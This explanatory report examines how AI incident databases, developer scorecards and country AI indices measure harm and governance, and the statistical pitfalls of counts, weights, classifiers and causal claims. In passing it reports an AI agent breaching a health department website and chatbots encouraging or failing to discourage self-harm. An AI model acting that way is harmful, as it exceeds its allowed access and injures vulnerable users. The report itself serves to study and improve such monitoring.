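# Measurement validity and causal inference in AI incident and governance indices

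## What are AI incident and governance indices, and what would make one valid?

AI incident and governance indices are counts, grades and rankings that organisations publish to show how much harm artificial intelligence does and how well companies and governments control it. There are three kinds. Incident databases collect records of AI incidents, today mostly from news reports. Developer scorecards grade the companies that build AI models, and country indices rank states on their AI laws, institutions or capacity. Each published number stands for something that nobody can observe directly, such as safety or readiness, but policymakers, journalists and researchers often quote the number as if it were the thing itself.

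### The three families

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes incidents such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a facial recognition system leading to the arrest of an innocent person. A community of contributors submits reports, and human editors sort them into distinct incidents, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, instead uses language models to sort news stories for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 18,935 entries in November 2026. AIAAIC, an independent public-interest project, covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes algorithms and automation along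 with AI. Its repository held more than 1,500 entries by 2024, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024).

These totals count different things. OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. For example, one entry from 10 November 2026 describes an incident in Turkey, where fraudsters used AI to imitate the writing style of people whose WhatsApp accounts they had hacked, and took money from those people's contacts. Another entry from that day describes a hazard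 in Bulgaria, where the ombudsman warned that a proposed automated review of disability decisions could cause people to lose their benefits. The AI Incident Database uses "incident" for both harms and near-harms, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that databases with different definitions may capture different types of events.

The AI Safety Index is a developer scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts gives letter grades to leading AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another developer scorecard, is by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their large general-purpose models.

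Country indices are more common. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* sorts them into indices of AI development and adoption, indices of AI governance, and a few that cover both. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services; the 2024 edition covered 188 countries. The AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) combines data on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation for 174 countries. The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation), from a research team led from Beijing, covers a country's AI development and AI governance. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), researchers score government policy, the work of civil society groups and the conditions that enable both.

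The publishers intend these indices for decision-makers. The OECD launched its monitor to provide evidence for policy and regulation. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, names central banks, intergovernmental organisations, companies and researchers among those who rely on the AI Incident Database. He runs the database and was appealing for sponsors, so he had reason to overstate its use, but others do cite its numbers. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index Report, cites the database's count of 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, as evidence that documented incidents "continued to rise". A hurried reader could easily mistake this 55% increase in recorded incidents for a 55% increase in harm.

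### From construct to score

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something, such as safety or readiness, that an index is supposed to measure but nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use socioeconomic status as an example in *Measurement and Fairness*. Researchers infer it from income, wealth, education or occupation, and each choice involves an assumption. If they use income alone, they will underestimate the status of an artist with a fortune and low earnings.

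Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. The first is a background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to it. Researchers then choose and define one meaning, choose indicators for it, and score the cases. For a developer scorecard, the background concept might be AI safety, and the chosen meaning might be the chance that a company's models cause severe harm. An indicator is a single scored item, such as whether the company publishes its risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which it would add safeguards or stop). A company that publishes them scores 1, and one that does not scores 0.

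Something can go wrong at each step. A company may publish thresholds and ignore them, which is a measurement problem. Someone who thinks safety should mean protecting ordinary users from fraud and bad advice disagrees with the definition, and better scoring will not resolve that. Jacobs and Wallach regard disputes about definitions as debates about values, and want people to conduct them openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics.

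Most scorecards and country indices are composite indices, which combine many indicators into one score using chosen weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the work into ten steps, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. One step, normalisation, puts indicators with different units on a common scale. The min-max method does this by subtracting the lowest value in the group from a country's value and dividing by the range. If internet use runs from 20% to 95% across the countries in an index, a country at 60% scores (60 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 0.53. Because the lowest and highest values set the scale, one extreme country can change the other countries' scores.

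Weighting and aggregation then merge the indicators. The simplest composite is a weighted sum,

CI = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

where each I is a normalised indicator, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The table shows two invented developers, scored on three indicators and combined in three ways.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes risk thresholds | 1.0 | 0.4 |
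| Allows outside testing | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Protects whistleblowers | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Composite: equal weights** | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Composite: half the weight on outside testing, a quarter on each other indicator** | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Composite: equal weights, geometric mean** | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Developer A leads with equal weights and trails under both alternatives, although neither company has changed its conduct. The geometric mean (multiply the three scores and take the cube root) hurts A because a high score on one indicator makes up less for a low score on another. Equal weighting is as much a judgement as any other scheme. The Global Index on Responsible AI, for instance, weights its five dimensions equally and then applies a penalty for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Because these choices can change the ranking, the handbook recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which an index's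 makers vary their choices and report how far the ranks move.

An incident count also rests on a measurement model, though it looks simpler. The construct might be the harm AI does, and the indicator is a database entry. Anyone who reads the count as a measure of harm assumes that the number of entries rises and falls with harm.

### Reliability

Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. One way to check it is to repeat the measurement later. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. Similarly, a developer whose practices stayed the same should get roughly the same grade in the next edition of an index. If the publisher changes the definitions,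 indicators or method between editions, this creates a series break, and figures from before and after it are not comparable.

Another check is to have two people score the same cases separately. Raw agreement flatters them, because two graders who mostly answer "yes" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

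Suppose two graders each mark 80 of 100 items "yes" and agree on 84. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, well below the raw agreement of 84%. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes that Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, should be at least 0.67 for exploratory evaluations of AI agents and at least 0.80 for scores used to decide on deployment or regulatory compliance. These thresholds are conventions, and other authors use different ones.

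A highly reliable measure can still be wrong. Random errors cancel out when researchers average many measurements, but errors that lean one way remain. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites in which both sexes overstated their height, men more often and by more. Averaging a million such profiles would still overstate the users' average height. Similarly, twenty coders could agree perfectly on the number of AI incidents in an English-language news archive and all miss a harm that only a Vietnamese newspaper covered.

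### Four tests of validity

Validity is how well a number measures the construct it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and researchers argue for it with several kinds of evidence. They describe seven aspects of validity, and the four below matter most for AI indices.

Content validity is the extent to which the indicators cover the whole construct and nothing outside it. A safety scorecard based only on published company policies would lack it because it omits how the models behave. Content validity depends largely on what an index's makers say they are measuring. The methodology paper *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) states that the index covers the existence and characteristics of governance measures but does not directly assess whether they work. A reader who takes a high rank as proof of effective protection is treating the index as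 a measure of a different construct.

Convergent validity is agreement with other, already trusted measures of the same construct. Two indices of government readiness for AI should rank countries in broadly similar order, but if they agreed perfectly, the newer index would add nothing. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) states in advance that the transparency scores in the AI Pluralism Index, a scorecard for AI providers, should correlate with outside transparency ratings without overlapping completely. The other measure also has to be independent. The incident tracker in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* takes its raw reports from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two would be very little evidence of validity.

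Discriminant validity means that a score does not track a different construct more closely than it should. If a ranking of AI governance nearly matched a ranking by income per head, it would probably be measuring wealth. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American healthcare, where models chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs as a proxy for their needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, although Black Americans are on average in worse health. Patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of need, so the score reflected access as well as illness.

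Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a relevant outcome that its makers did not build into it. Developers with high safety grades, for example, should later cause fewer incidents for the same exposure, meaning the amount of AI use in which a given harm could occur. A weak correlation can be hard to interpret, because random error in either measure weakens the observed correlation. By a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation would average only about 0.35.

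### Describing, predicting and explaining by a cause

Even a valid measure supports some claims better than others. "The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025" is a description, which requires only an accurate count. "Countries with AI laws this year will have more recorded incidents next year" is a prediction, which can be right, and useful to an insurer, even if the laws have no effect on incidents. "The law reduced incidents" is a causal claim. It compares what happened with what would have happened in the same country without the law. Nobody can observe the second case, so researchers have to find a convincing substitute for it. Advice on which laws to pass depends on causal claims.

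A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and it can make the two correlate even when the first has no effect on the second. Suppose ten countries with a large AI industry have 50 recorded incidents each, and ten with a small one have 5 each. Eight countries in the first group have an AI law, but only two in the second do. Countries with a law then average 41 incidents and countries without one average 14, so the laws appear to increase incidents. Yet within each group, countries with and without a law have the same number of incidents, so the size of the industry accounts for the whole gap.

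Reverse causation occurs when the supposed outcome influences the supposed cause. In Australia, the prime minister announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June, according to an OECD monitor entry for 10 November 2026. An analyst who noted only that strong governance and serious incidents occur in the same places could wrongly conclude that the regulator led to the breach.

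Selection bias is distortion that occurs when cases enter the data for reasons related to what is being studied. The editors of the AI Incident Database tell users to treat it as representative of "public incidents", not of all known ones. Because such databases depend on media coverage, they overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Suppose a famous company and an obscure one each cause 200 harms in a year. If the reporting probability, the chance that a harm ends up in the database, is 10% for the famous company and 1% for the obscure one, the database will show about 20 incidents for the first and 2 for the second. Collecting data the same way for ten more years would leave the ratio at ten to one.

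## How does a harm become a counted AI incident?

An appendix to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to be counted: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The probability that a harm is reported depends on its chance of passing each filter. Victims, companies, journalists and the database's own staff or software control different filters.

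### The six filters

The paper's example of a harm that databases will probably miss is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Someone must first detect the harm, but an applicant sees only one refusal, and the pattern appears only to someone who compares many applications. Someone must then attribute the harm to an AI system, and many applicants would blame their own income. A record of the harm must also survive, and a lender that replaces the model may delete the old scores. Someone who has the record must then disclose it to a journalist, a court or a regulator, which the lender has little reason to do. The database must pick up the resulting article, which may be in a language that few contributors read. Finally, the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. Editors of the AI Incident Database file a statistical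 disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", their term for a hazard, so this harm could reach the database and still not be counted as an incident.

The table sets invented pass rates for this harm beside invented rates for a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.

| Filter | Fatal car crash | Biased credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | 1.0 | 0.3 |
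| Attribution: someone recognises AI's role | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Reporting probability (all six multiplied)** | **0.648** | **0.0015** |

The database would record about 650 of every 1,000 such crashes but only one or two of every 1,000 credit cases. The ratio is 432 to 1, although no single filter favours the crash by more than 4.5 to 1. Even if each filter passes 80% of the harms that reach it, only 26% pass all six. If each passes 50%, fewer than 2% do.

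The multiplication works only if each rate is the share that passes among harms that have reached that filter. Multiplying rates measured separately on all harms would usually give too low a result, because the same harms tend to fail at several filters. A change in any filter's rate also affects the count as much as a proportional change in the number of harms. If journalists learned to ask about algorithms and the attribution rate for credit cases rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the database would record twice as many credit cases with no extra harm.

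### The AI Incident Database: submissions and editors

According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the database began with a research assistant who took keywords from two existing sets of links, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. Today the database relies on submissions from the public, most of them news articles. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to have read, though some set up keyword alerts or search for cases.

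*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks editors whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual harm or a credible near-harm, and adequate evidence, and whether the system helped to cause the harm. To answer the last question, it suggests considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The editors do not investigate the facts themselves, so the incidents in this database are alleged.

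In the guide's examples, filing a legal brief with citations that a chatbot made up is an incident, but spotting them in a private draft normally is not. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power has caused a near-harm, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually has not. A built-in safeguard that works therefore tends to keep an event out of the database.

Editors also decide how many incidents a set of reports describes. When a news article, lawsuit or regulator's notice covers an event they already have, they add it as another report under the same incident. Repeated failures are harder to count. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced the "variant" for an event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident, because they expected generative AI to make the number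 of incidents rise sharply. Editors may still open a new incident if merging would hide distinct people or places. They can treat a disinformation campaign as one incident, or also open separate incidents for notable events within it.

Some cases have no obviously right count. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe four kinds of ambiguity that they met in their own work:

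- **Time.** In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and editors could have opened an incident for each family. The database has one.
- **Multiplicity.** The same system can fail many people in the same way. Some crashes of Tesla cars have their own entries, while another entry covers a US regulator's investigation after more than a dozen fatal accidents.
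- **Harm to society.** One entry concerns YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual user suffered harm.
- **Missing facts.** Outsiders rarely know how a system worked or how many people it affected. Even the company may have lost the records, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system, though the guide's causal question depends on it.

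Each of these entries adds one to the total, as a minor collision does. The total could therefore rise because there was more harm or because editors split events more finely.

Yearly figures also depend on how editors date incidents and on changes to the rules. Editors date an incident by when the harm happened and use the publication date only as a last resort. An article submitted in 2026 about a harm in 2021 therefore raises the 2021 total, so figures for past years can keep growing. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a "growing rule set". Version 2 of the guide came out on 1 October 2026, and editors do not have to update every older entry to match it.

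The number of reports per incident depends on individual submitters, so it may not reflect public interest. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, between 1 and 58 per incident. One prolific submitter often supplied many of an incident's reports. One such submitter said informally that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Richards and colleagues therefore decided not to treat the number of reports as a key factor in their analysis.

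The same few people can also influence the incident count. Seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suspect that this focus may come from the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

### The OECD monitor: an automated pipeline

The OECD monitor does not rely on submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out a daily process in five steps:

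1. Event Registry, a news intelligence service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with concepts. The monitor retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". It analyses about 1,000 events a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
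3. The models classify each article in the event separately, using its text, and the most common label wins. Suppose GPT-4o has called an event an incident, but the models label two of its three articles as hazards. The event becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as either, the event drops out.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and metadata such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles from different outlets, which the system picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
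5. The system turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor. If o3-mini judges that one of them belongs with the new event, the system groups the two. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

The vote in step 3 guards against a misleading summary, but it gives every article the same weight, so a careless agency story that many newspapers reprint could outvote one well-researched article. Step 4 happens only once, when the entry is added, so if an injured person dies a week later, the severity rating may still show an injury.

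The monitor's methodology page gives its output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. Both figures were on the page in September 2025 and still there in December 2026, with no explanation of the difference. Growth in the monitor's total suggests that the higher figure is closer. The monitor held 14,530 entries when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* was written, around May 2026, and about 18,935 in November. That is roughly 4,400 more in six months, or about 25 a day, although the increase may include older events that the OECD added late. Counting dated entries would give a better daily rate than either published figure.

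### Late articles, duplicates and composite stories

The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, which usually covers the peak of the reporting. It then stops adding articles to that event's entry, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Step 5 should catch the repeat, but the summary of a lawsuit may not closely resemble the summary of the death that led to it.

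Suppose a chatbot user dies in March, the family sues in November, the company settles the following January, and a newspaper publishes a long analysis in February. Editors of the AI Incident Database would attach all four stories to one incident. The OECD monitor could count them as four incidents across two calendar years.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* checked this for one type of harm, using a language model to search both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicide among US users. The researchers then inspected the matches themselves.

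| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: separate cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 |

The cleaned OECD results exclude duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. The uncleaned count rises almost tenfold, while the cleaned count rises from one case to three, which is too few to show a trend. Suicides linked to chatbots also attract more lawsuits and commentary than most AI harms, so the overcount is probably smaller for other harms.

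The AI Incident Database had fewer repeats, but its entries varied widely in how many harms they covered. Of its 12 entries on this subject for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite stories. The search tool estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the composite stories. Under the October 2026 guide, editors should leave out test results and aggregate claims unless they document a concrete event. If editors had applied that rule strictly to 2025, they might have recorded about half as many entries.

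An inflated count can still be far below the real number of harms, because so many harms never pass the six filters. The paper treats even a database with duplicates as a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm.

### The series break of November 2024

In November 2024 the OECD replaced the method behind its monitor. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier version, in which a smaller language model judged whether each sentence, taken alone, described an AI incident involving a given pair of names, such as Tesla and Autopilot. That version defined an incident as an unexpected or unintended event that resulted in harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". A harmless malfunction could therefore count, while a deliberate deepfake fraud fitted the wording badly. The current definition requires harm, or a plausible route to it, and clearly includes misuse.

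The developers tested the older model on 245 examples of incidents and 94 examples of other events. Of the sentences it accepted, 89% described incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the incidents (its recall). These figures imply that it accepted about 220 of the 245 incidents, but also about 27 of the 94 other events, or 29%. The developers had deliberately chosen non-incidents that resembled incidents, so the error rate on ordinary news was probably lower.

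Even a low error rate matters when incidents are rare. If 20 of 1,000 events in a day are real incidents or hazards, a classifier that accepts 90% of these and 2% of the others will produce 18 correct entries and about 20 false ones. The same arithmetic applies to the newer models, for which the OECD's methodology page gives no precision or recall.

The figures from before and after November 2024 form two separate series because the definition, the unit of analysis and the software all changed. The OECD set out to fix this break by annotating the older entries again with the new method, but it is unclear whether it has finished. The methodology page described the work as under way in September 2025 and in the same words in December 2026, so either the work is incomplete or nobody has updated the page. Finishing the work might not fully fix the break. The page refers to annotating incidents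 and hazards that the monitor had already collected. If the OECD does only that, it can remove false entries but cannot add events that the older model missed.

The series has probably had at least one smaller break since. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, so the monitor must have used something else to write metadata and group events in its first months under the new method. Until the OECD publishes a dated log of such changes, the safest comparisons are between periods well after November 2024.

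### Do models and people classify incidents alike?

Researchers also use language models to sort incidents after they have entered a database. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses one to classify every entry in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. MIT says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the tracker's page gives no figures and refers to a forthcoming article. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier version of the tool. Spot-checks by Mylius, who developed it, suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

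Errors of that size can distort the count of severe incidents because few incidents are severe. Suppose 50 incidents are truly severe and 200 are one level below. If the model rates 10% of each group one level too low and another 10% one level too high, the count will lose 5 severe incidents and gain 20 that are not severe. The total will be 65, which is 30% too high, even though the errors were equally common in both directions.

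Matching human agreement may also be a low bar. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tested its own search tool, which is separate from MIT's, against three people on self-driving vehicle injuries and four people on chatbot harms. On whether an incident fitted the question, pairs of people reached an average Cohen's kappa of only 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. The model agreed more closely with the same people, at 0.69 and 0.81. But on the narrower question of whether the vehicle incident involved the specified harm, the people agreed with each other at 0.80, and the model agreed with them at only 0.51. The test covered two topics and a single run of one model, and the paper calls it a sanity check.

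Much of the disagreement comes from the categories. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases for harms to workers in August 2024, when the OECD still used its older method. The OECD monitor listed 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States since January 2023. Ledford classified 57 of all 721 incidents then in the AI Incident Database as related to labour. The OECD's "workers" tag included people who build AI systems, and 35% of its entries were future threats, while Ledford excluded speculative harms.

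Ledford also found that articles about the same incident framed it differently, and that labour was often in the background. Whether an incident looks like a labour issue can therefore depend on which articles people submitted.

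## Does a rising incident count mean that AI is becoming more dangerous?

A rising incident count does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the count also rises when people use AI more or when databases record a larger share of harms. Researchers have tried to separate these causes, and most of their estimates suggest that harm per use has fallen since 2023. However, the estimates depend heavily on companies' own figures and on rough proxies for usage.

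### The counts from 2024 to 2026

The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also charts the OECD monitor, whose monthly count of incidents (excluding hazards) peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, cites the yearly totals as a sign that documented harm is accelerating and that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check that it is safe.

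In spring 2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The combined total grew by roughly 4,400 over the next six months. If 63% of the new entries were incidents, as in the existing total, the monitor added about 465 incidents a month, more than in the January peak. However, some of the new entries may describe older events.

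The AI Incident Database has also grown faster. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* series (2025, 2026), it added 101 incident entries from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July. Many of these entries describe events from earlier years.

Even the yearly totals are unsettled. TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, which would make growth since 2024 48% instead of 55%. Stanford HAI warns that its totals may differ from the database's current ones, because late entries keep raising the figures for past years. A fair comparison would count each year's incidents after the same delay, for instance three months after the year ended.

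Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. But both depend mostly on news reports, so more coverage of AI harms would raise both counts.

### Three factors behind every count

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three factors that a raw count mixes together. Written as an equation, they are:

count = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability

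Suppose people have 10 million risky conversations with chatbots in a year, one in 1,000 of these causes harm, and a database records one in 500 of those harms. The incident count is then 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 20. If the database can list the same harm more than once, the last factor is the average number of entries per harm.

The equation also holds for changes between years. The AI Incident Database's count grew by a factor of 362 / 233 = 1.55 from 2024 to 2025, so the growth factors for AI use, harm per use and reporting probability must multiply to 1.55. Nobody knows how much AI use grew in the settings where harm could occur. If it had tripled, for example, harm per use multiplied by reporting probability would have fallen to 1.55 / 3 = 0.52 of its 2024 level.

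The count cannot show how that fall divides between the two. For each set of assumptions, the table gives the factor by which harm per use would have to change to produce the 55% rise in the count. A value above 1 means AI became more dangerous per use.

| | Reporting probability halved | Reporting probability unchanged | Reporting probability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use grew by 20%** | 2.59 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
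| **Use doubled** | 1.55 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| **Use tripled** | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The same count is therefore compatible with AI having become two and a half times as harmful per use or only a quarter as harmful. Harm per use rose only if the product of use and reporting probability grew by less than a factor of 1.55.

"More dangerous" can also mean that AI does more harm in total, which is exposure times harm per use. If the reporting probability stayed the same, total harm rose by 55%, however much use grew, and even if each use became much safer. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire would care about the total, while someone deciding whether to use a chatbot would care about harm per use.

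### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* applies the decomposition to one type of harm. The researchers begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what counts as a harmful event and over what period. They ask about conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They want to know in how many of these, per calendar year, the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it. A bad response counts as a harm under this definition whether or not the user is then injured.

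The incident databases were of little use for answering this. Once the researchers had removed duplicates and composite stories, the OECD monitor held one matching case for 2024 and three for 2025. The three cases in 2025 harmed four people. Hardly any bad response leads to a news story, so the researchers used the databases only to set a minimum. They built their main estimates from other sources:

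1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers interpolated the months between.
2. They scaled these numbers up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%, and took the 18% of users who are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
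3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot and every month.
4. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that ChatGPT gave undesired responses in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

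| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per risky conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

On these estimates, total harm rose while harm per use fell to 0.56 of its former level. The researchers call this pattern "Mitigating". When harm per use rises along with exposure, they call it "Escalating". To allow for uncertainty, they assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within these ranges. The pattern was Mitigating in 58.6% of draws, Escalating in 9.8%, and too unclear to classify in the remaining 31.6%. The ranges are the researchers' rough judgement, so the 58.6% is not a measured probability.

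The greater weakness is how they calculated harm. They had no separate count of bad responses, so they multiplied the number of risky conversations by the failure rate from OpenAI's tests. Dividing the result by the number of conversations just gives that failure rate back. The fall to 0.56 is OpenAI's reported improvement, averaged over the months of 2025. If OpenAI's figures are biased, random draws around the estimates will not correct the bias.

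Those figures are uncertain for several reasons. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the rates may be too high for ordinary ones. The company published no data for models before GPT-4o, released in May 2024, so the rate for the first months of that year is a guess. Models also tend to respond worse in long conversations, and in several of the reported suicides the users had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

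The direction of the trend depends less on the assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If other chatbots accounted for 35% of risky conversations in 2025 and still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60% = 43%, and harm per use would have fallen to 0.71 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56. Harm per use could still have risen for some groups. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are drawn to chatbots that play characters. Character.AI, the largest such service, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. The researchers suggest analysing teenagers and character chatbots separately.

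The exposure estimate is also rough. A total of 243 million weekly users would be more than two-thirds of the US population, so it probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots.

Yearly totals also hide a rise and fall in the weekly number of bad responses. The researchers' own inputs imply about 51,000 risky conversations a week in January 2024, when there were 34 million users, and about 31,000 bad responses at a 60% failure rate. For December 2025, they imply about 365,000 risky conversations a week and, at an 8% failure rate, about 29,000 bad responses. The weekly number of bad responses peaked at well over 100,000 in the summer of 2025 before returning to about its January 2024 level. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

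### When a reporting bias cancels out

An incomplete database can still show a trend correctly if it captures the same share of harms every year. Suppose a database catches 1% of harms, and the true number rises from 10,000 to 15,000. Entries then rise from 100 to 150. The database understates the number of harms by a factor of 100, but it shows the correct growth of 50% because the 1% cancels out in the ratio of the two counts.

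If a database records 1% of 10,000 harms, it has 100 entries. The count would rise to 150 if the number of harms grew to 15,000, or if it stayed the same and the share recorded rose to 1.5%, and nothing in the database would show which had happened.

The overall reporting probability can change even if the probability for each type of harm stays the same. Suppose a database records 5% of deepfake scams and 0.5% of discriminatory decisions. In a year with 1,000 of each, it records 55 incidents. If scams rise to 1,500 and discriminatory decisions fall to 500, it records about 78, a rise of 41%, although there are still 2,000 harms in total.

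The mix of recorded incidents has changed. TIME reported in January 2026 that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents in which people came to harm through their own interactions with AI, such as delusions linked to ChatGPT, rose. Incidents involving malicious users, especially scammers and spreaders of disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. These shifts may not reflect a change in the mix of harms themselves, because a scam that uses a recognisable celebrity makes an easier news story than a biased hiring tool.

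### Has reporting stayed constant?

The people who run the AI Incident Database have changed how much effort they put into finding incidents and where they look. The database's intake fell in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents. A trend line that starts in 2022 therefore starts too low and exaggerates later growth.

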